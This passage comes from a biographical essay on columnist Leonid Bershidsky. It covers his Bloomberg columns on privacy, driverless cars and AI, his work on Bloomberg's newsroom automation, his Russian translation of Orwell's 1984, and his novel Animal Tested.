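Bershidsky was firmer about Facebook itself, writing in October 2017 that the company should not escape tougher regulation after failing to stop malicious actors from using it to influence opinion. But that December, when the United States repealed net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, he saw little to fear. He expected the providers to avoid angering their customers, according to The Japan Times.

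In spring 2018 he wrote three columns on privacy, just after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data from an academic. On 26 March, in a column that TechCentral published as *Only a tech revolution will restore privacy*, he argued that users could not regain control of their data by changing their settings, because websites automatically passed browsing histories to advertisers, and data brokers kept files that nobody could easily delete.

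He hoped that companies with other ways of making money would replace the old ones. His example was Telegram, a messaging service with 170 million users, which was raising money to build an economy around its own cryptocurrency. Telegram could fund itself with a percentage of the transactions, and the owners of its channels could sell advertising by subject, without collecting personal data. Bershidsky admitted that none of this existed yet. He did not expect search engines or the strongest publishers to change in the same way. For these, he wanted users to choose between paying for a service without tracking and receiving a share of the advertising revenue from their data. If platforms refused to offer that choice, regulators could force them to.

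On 19 April, in *Why Facebook fears Europe's new privacy rules*, also in TechCentral, Bershidsky attacked Facebook's plan to move users outside Europe from its Irish to its American jurisdiction, where the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not protect them. He took the plan as the best evidence that Facebook's apologies for mishandling data were insincere. The GDPR, due to take effect on 25 May, requires companies to ask in plain language for consent to each use of personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue, which for Facebook would have been $1.6 billion. Bershidsky also wrote that Facebook had correctly labelled him as having come back from a trip a week earlier, and that he had no idea how it knew.

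Six days later he proposed a remedy in *Tech is getting EU privacy rules all wrong*. Companies were technically complying with the regulation by publishing documents that hardly anyone would finish. Twitter's new privacy policy was more than 8,800 words long. Bershidsky wanted a table with three columns: the purpose of the collection, the type of data, and boxes for "I agree" and "I object". If a company could not provide its service without the data, ticking "I object" would bring up an explanation and a link to the local privacy watchdog's complaint form. He doubted that the EU would insist on anything like it, but suggested that a bold company could win customers through honest compliance.

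Bershidsky wanted voters to decide on driverless cars. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two days later, in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Should Be Put to the Vote*, he argued that the statistics were not yet good enough to support the industry's main argument, that self-driving cars would save lives because most crashes result from driver error. Americans had 1.18 road deaths per 100 million miles, while the two biggest test programmes had driven about 8 million miles between them and already had one death. That is about ten times the human rate, although one death is too few to calculate a reliable rate.

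He also questioned the first police statements, which suggested that the car was not at fault. It was going 38 miles an hour in a 35 zone, in the dark, and the safety driver said she could not have avoided Herzberg. Bershidsky asked whether a machine built for safety should have been going much more slowly. Uber earned more when its cars completed more rides, so he did not think the company could be neutral about speed. He proposed letting voters in each city decide whether to allow tests, and for which purposes. He expected them to be more willing to accept deliveries, or transport for elderly and disabled people, than robot taxis.

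### Two columns on AI, four years apart

In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Is Like New Space Race*, from January 2019, Bershidsky described a year of "relentless" hype and small advances. He wrote that machines still beat people only at narrow tasks or in carefully constructed settings. Microsoft had announced that its software translated Chinese news as well as humans did, but he found in the underlying paper that human evaluators had scored its accuracy at only 50 to 70 per cent. He was more impressed by medical imaging, where a Google system graded prostate cancer more accurately than American pathologists.

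Most of the column was about international competition. European politicians feared that Europe was falling behind, and Germany's economy minister supported a state-led AI company modelled on Airbus. Bershidsky thought this unnecessary. Europe published 28 per cent of the world's AI papers, against 25 per cent for China and 17 per cent for the United States, and about a quarter of the organisations working on AI were in the EU. But he also reported that the United States was far ahead in patents, and that it and China led in papers at the main AI conferences, so his figures were less reassuring for Europe than his conclusion.

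By January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he had a much higher opinion of AI. He wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that its abilities were "already enough" for most consumers and most commercial uses, and that its errors would get fixed. He argued that digital tools had made creative work too easy, and that people whose writing or art a machine could match would have to accept that they were in the wrong job. He included his own trade and his family in this warning, since his wife and elder daughter were artists.

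He called it "pointless" to demand more regulation or copyright protection, arguing that human artists had always borrowed from one another and machines should be free to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with his March 2018 column, which called for platforms to pay people for their data. He could have answered that a browsing history is private and a published picture is not, but he did not discuss why an artist whose work trains a model should receive nothing.

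He believed that truly original writers were safe. To show this, he asked ChatGPT for a poem in the style of Samuel Taylor Coleridge and compared it with Coleridge's "The Knight's Tomb". He found the chatbot's poem banal and called its creator "mediocre by design". The test was weak because he compared one attempt by an early chatbot with the work of a famous poet, then drew a conclusion about all later models. He advised lesser writers to do their best to join the winning side. Bershidsky had already done so, as the note under the column described him as a former Europe columnist now on the Bloomberg News Automation Team.

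## What does he do at Bloomberg News now, and what does he say about AI?

### From the column to the newsroom

Bershidsky was on the automation team by January 2023, but it is unclear when he joined. A biography from about 2024 by his literary agency, BGS Agency, says he was Bloomberg's Europe columnist until the Covid pandemic broke out in 2020 and continued writing columns through 2023. He could therefore have moved to the newsroom at any time between the outbreak and January 2023.

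Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, lists three of his later columns about the war in Ukraine, all from 2022. In June he wrote about the Kremlin's silence on its plans for the territories it had seized, in July about the threat to Africa's food supply, and in September about Putin's changing claim to power. The list has a gap between January 2019 and June 2022, but this reflects what the newspaper chose to print. The Moscow Times carried his columns throughout 2019.

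His last firmly dated column is *Wagner mutiny leaves Putin a naked emperor*, published in The Dominion Post on 30 June 2023. A week earlier Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary army, had marched on Moscow, then turned back in return for immunity. Bershidsky thought that Prigozhin had never been strong enough for a coup, but that Putin had shown weakness by bargaining with him, and that hardly anyone had come to Putin's defence. He doubted that Prigozhin would be safe in Belarus, because Putin liked to hunt down people he considered traitors. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The author's note again lists Bershidsky as a member of the automation team.

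These columns contradict a remark in *Animal Tested by Leonid Bershidsky* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Alexander Baunov's review of Bershidsky's latest novel. Baunov writes that after Bloomberg Bershidsky "disappeared from public life for five years". Five years before September 2026 would be 2021, which fits the end of his regular column. But he was still commenting on Russian politics in mid-2023, and he had changed departments at Bloomberg without leaving the company.

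BGS Agency calls him a proficient coder and "technical lead of Bloomberg's News Innovation Lab". The agency wrote its biography of him to sell a novel, and not all of it is accurate. For example, the agency says he and his family "were forced to emigrate", although in 2014 he had insisted that nobody had driven him out. The job title is more believable, because it fits the author's notes and Bloomberg could easily have contradicted it. It is unclear whether he still holds that title, since Meduza described his work in August 2026 without giving one.

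### What newsroom automation does at Bloomberg

Meduza says that his job is to deploy AI and free journalists from routine work. Reporting company earnings is a good example of such work. Traders want the main figures within seconds of a company publishing its quarterly results. Roush (2018), in *Quarter of Bloomberg content has some automation*, quotes Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, on how this worked when Micklethwait arrived in 2015. A team of "Speed" reporters sent out headlines on the terminal, Bloomberg's data service for financial professionals, and tried to beat Reuters by a few seconds. About ten minutes later, another reporter wrote a fuller story with the numbers, the market's reaction and perhaps a quote from an analyst.

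Software can do much of this because companies report the same items every quarter. In the simplest automation, a program finds the profit and revenue in a structured file and inserts them into a prewritten sentence. *A new era of AI-assisted journalism at Bloomberg* (2024) describes such rules-based headlines as an early stage of Bloomberg's automation. A language model writes the sentence itself, so it can handle less regular documents, but it can also make mistakes that a fixed template would prevent.

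In April 2016, Micklethwait announced a ten-person team to find ways of using automation across Bloomberg's editorial products (Poynter, 2016). The team was meant partly to cover "commodity news", the basic facts that every agency reports, so that journalists would have more time for their own stories. By 2018, about a quarter of Bloomberg's content involved some automation, according to Roush's headline. Bershidsky was still writing columns then and joined the automation operation after others had built it.

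By 2024 the News Innovation Lab oversaw hundreds of bots that wrote financial stories, some with a journalist's help and some without. Bloomberg's April 2026 job notice *Senior Software Engineer* puts the output at about 12,000 stories a day on subjects such as earnings, economic indicators and bond issues. These stories account for more than 10 per cent of Bloomberg's total readership. A report on a single bond issue may interest only a few clients, but once the program exists, writing one for every issue costs very little.

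Bloomberg also uses generative AI, which composes new text. FIPP's *Bloomberg launches Gen AI news summaries to enhance user experience* describes three-point summaries at the top of news articles on the terminal, which help readers decide whether to read on. Subject experts assess the summaries to help the company improve the model. According to the job notice, Bloomberg is also developing an editing assistant for its journalists.

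None of these accounts names Bershidsky. If he was the lab's technical lead in 2024, he probably had some part in its newer tools, but no evidence connects him to any particular one.

### AI "in the servants' quarters"

In 2026 Bershidsky gave an interview of more than two hours to Elizaveta Osetinskaya, a former editor of Forbes Russia who had once worked under him. Meduza published a few excerpts about AI. It translated its article into English with an AI model and had an editor check the result, a division of labour similar to the one Bershidsky favours. Because of the translation, it is best not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of his quotes in English.

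He expressed "enormous respect" for efforts to develop more advanced models and said that nobody could halt progress by force. He saw his own task as making sure that AI "knows its place", which he believed was "in the servants' quarters". This is a preference about how people should use the technology, and he offers no argument for it in the excerpts. It does suit his job, since a program that writes up bond issues does reporters' work for them.

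One reason he gives for believing that people will remain necessary is that human beings "aren't probabilistic". A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, whereas people, he said, can take risks "like drunken sailors" and are often irrational or self-destructive, and this keeps them half a step ahead. But irrational behaviour is easy to imitate, because a program can choose an unlikely option at random. It is also often expensive, and a trader who takes risks that way will usually lose money. To make the argument work, Bershidsky would have to show that human irrationality leads to good ideas as well as surprising ones. In his January 2023 column he had relied instead on originality, which readers at least want.

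He also argued that some part of the markets business would always have to be human, because every market rests on greed and fear and he doubted that models could fully satisfy either. He is probably right about greed and fear, since the money ultimately belongs to people who want more of it and are afraid of losing it. But those people can let software make every trade, so markets may need human owners and customers without needing human traders, or human journalists to write for those traders. He also said that people must supply the big ideas and philosophy behind the trading, but he doesn't explain why a model could not.

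His most persuasive point is that people will not "bow out willingly". They might refuse to give up their position even to a machine that did everything better, so the point doesn't depend on models having limits. However, he gives no reason to think they would succeed. The remark also seems hard to reconcile with his other arguments, because nobody would need to keep AI in its place if human nature guaranteed people the upper hand.

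In the excerpts, Bershidsky doesn't discuss the journalists whose routine work disappears. Some of them probably learned the trade by doing that work, and it isn't clear how their successors will learn it. In his 2023 column, he showed little sympathy for writers whom a machine could replace, but he may have softened since. He also doesn't address who should be responsible for an error in an automated story, or whether the stronger models he respects would be content, or even suited, to remain servants.

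### A new Russian *1984*

Osetinskaya also asked him about George Orwell's *1984*, which he had translated into Russian in 2019, while he was still a columnist. In *I Just Translated ‘1984’ Into Russian. I’m Gasping for Air* (2019), he describes the four months of work as suffocating. A Moscow publisher had suggested the translation because Orwell's work would come out of copyright on 1 January 2021. Bershidsky believed it would be the fifth official Russian version and the first since Soviet times.

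The Soviet Union banned the novel until 1988. Bershidsky first saw its title when he was 11 or 12, in a book list in émigré magazines he found in a closet at home. His mother then took the magazines away. The two best-known translations, by Vyacheslav Nedoshivin and Viktor Golyshev, appeared in 1988 and 1989, and some of their words for Orwell's inventions entered everyday Russian. Bershidsky did not look at either until he had finished his own translation.

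He translated several of the most famous words differently from them. Both had translated "newspeak" as *novoyaz*, from the Russian for "new language". Bershidsky chose *novorech*, "new speech", which an émigré edition of the 1950s had used. Golyshev disagreed when Bershidsky asked him about it. For "thoughtcrime", Bershidsky replaced the long *mysleprestupleniye* with *krivodum*, literally "crooked thinking". This is much closer to Orwell's clipped style, but it loses the idea that a thought can be a crime.

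By his own account, his most controversial choice was his translation of "Ingsoc", short for English Socialism, the ideology of Orwell's Oceania. Earlier translators had kept both halves of the name in *angsots*. Bershidsky wrote *anglism* to avoid tying the book specifically to left-wing totalitarianism and to make the ideology sound more nationalist. He was thinking of Putin's regime, with its patriotism and military victories, and also of Brexit and of nationalists in the United States and Germany. The change makes the novel easier to apply to present-day Russia, but it hides part of Orwell's satire, in which the party still calls itself socialist after betraying everything socialists had stood for.

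Bershidsky began with the appendix on newspeak, which Golyshev had left until last. The appendix implies that Oceania's regime fell, so he started with the idea that no tyranny lasts for ever. Nedoshivin sent him a list of Orwell's prophecies that had come true, but Bershidsky considered the book an "unfulfilled prophecy", because people who refused to think as they were told were still thwarting despotic governments. He admitted that he found it easier to express this optimism than to feel it.

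By June 2023 he had published the translation, along with a Russian version of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. BGS Agency's biography also lists *A Captive Finch*, his English translation of selected poems by Alexander Pushkin, which Freedom Letters was to publish in 2024.

### *Animal Tested*

Bershidsky wrote his latest novel, *Animal Tested*, in English, more than a decade after his detective stories. Meduza calls it *Provereno na zhivotnykh* ("Tested on Animals"). Its three plots are set in Moscow, Atlanta and Berlin in an alternative near future, and animals upset the established order in each. BGS Agency dated the novel 2024 in its first description and 2025 in a later description titled *Animal Tested*, when all the rights were still for sale.

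In Moscow, unusually intelligent crows attack first the priests and then the ruler, a strongman known to those close to him as Coach. His entourage sees his violent response as a sign of weakness and attempts a coup. Under house arrest with his mistress and their child, Coach decides his only way out is to join the crows and get a message to a loyal general. The coup fails, and by then he believes he is both a man and a crow.

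The Atlanta plot follows Lex, a biochemist who is testing an obesity pill on rats. The rats seem to want to communicate with her, so she smuggles in equipment to connect their brains to a computer and learns that they are suffering terribly. Her boss covets her findings, and she loses her job. She makes the results public and becomes the leader of a movement on behalf of animals and all the oppressed. According to Baunov, the movement reaches the White House.

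The Berlin plot is about rule by experts. During a pandemic, Germany's politicians have peacefully handed power to EGAL, an organisation resembling a think tank, whose name is also German for "all the same". Rainer Radtke runs one of its models. He watches hundreds of data feeds and proposes policies to keep the population's happiness from falling below 70 per cent. But a planning decision has led to the demolition of his childhood home and the death of his father, and he no longer believes in the system. He runs an illegal pub and breeds chihuahuas despite a national ban on dogs. His customers include retired politicians who want to return to power, and he helps them sabotage the models.

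Baunov reads the story as showing that a good average can hide much individual unhappiness. Everyone in its Germany is missing something, whether a dog, a beer hall or the old parliament. He traces the story to the Covid restrictions, which he says Bershidsky "clearly loathes". He objects that free countries could have kept the means of control that scientists had given them, but repealed the measures as soon as the pandemic and the fear of it subsided. Some anti-Covid measures remained in place outside Russia's Supreme Court and government buildings in Azerbaijan, and Baunov also names Turkmenistan and North Korea. He writes that people have predicted for decades that a liberal dictatorship would be worse than the old kind, while the old kind, with its batons and handcuffs, is still everywhere.

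This correctly answers anyone who expected the restrictions to become permanent. It is a weaker objection to the novel, because Bershidsky imagines a Germany where the politicians chose differently, and even there expert rule does not last. Baunov gives him credit for that. The old politicians regain power in Berlin with the help of some small dogs, while in Moscow the dictator defeats the coup and prepares for new wars.
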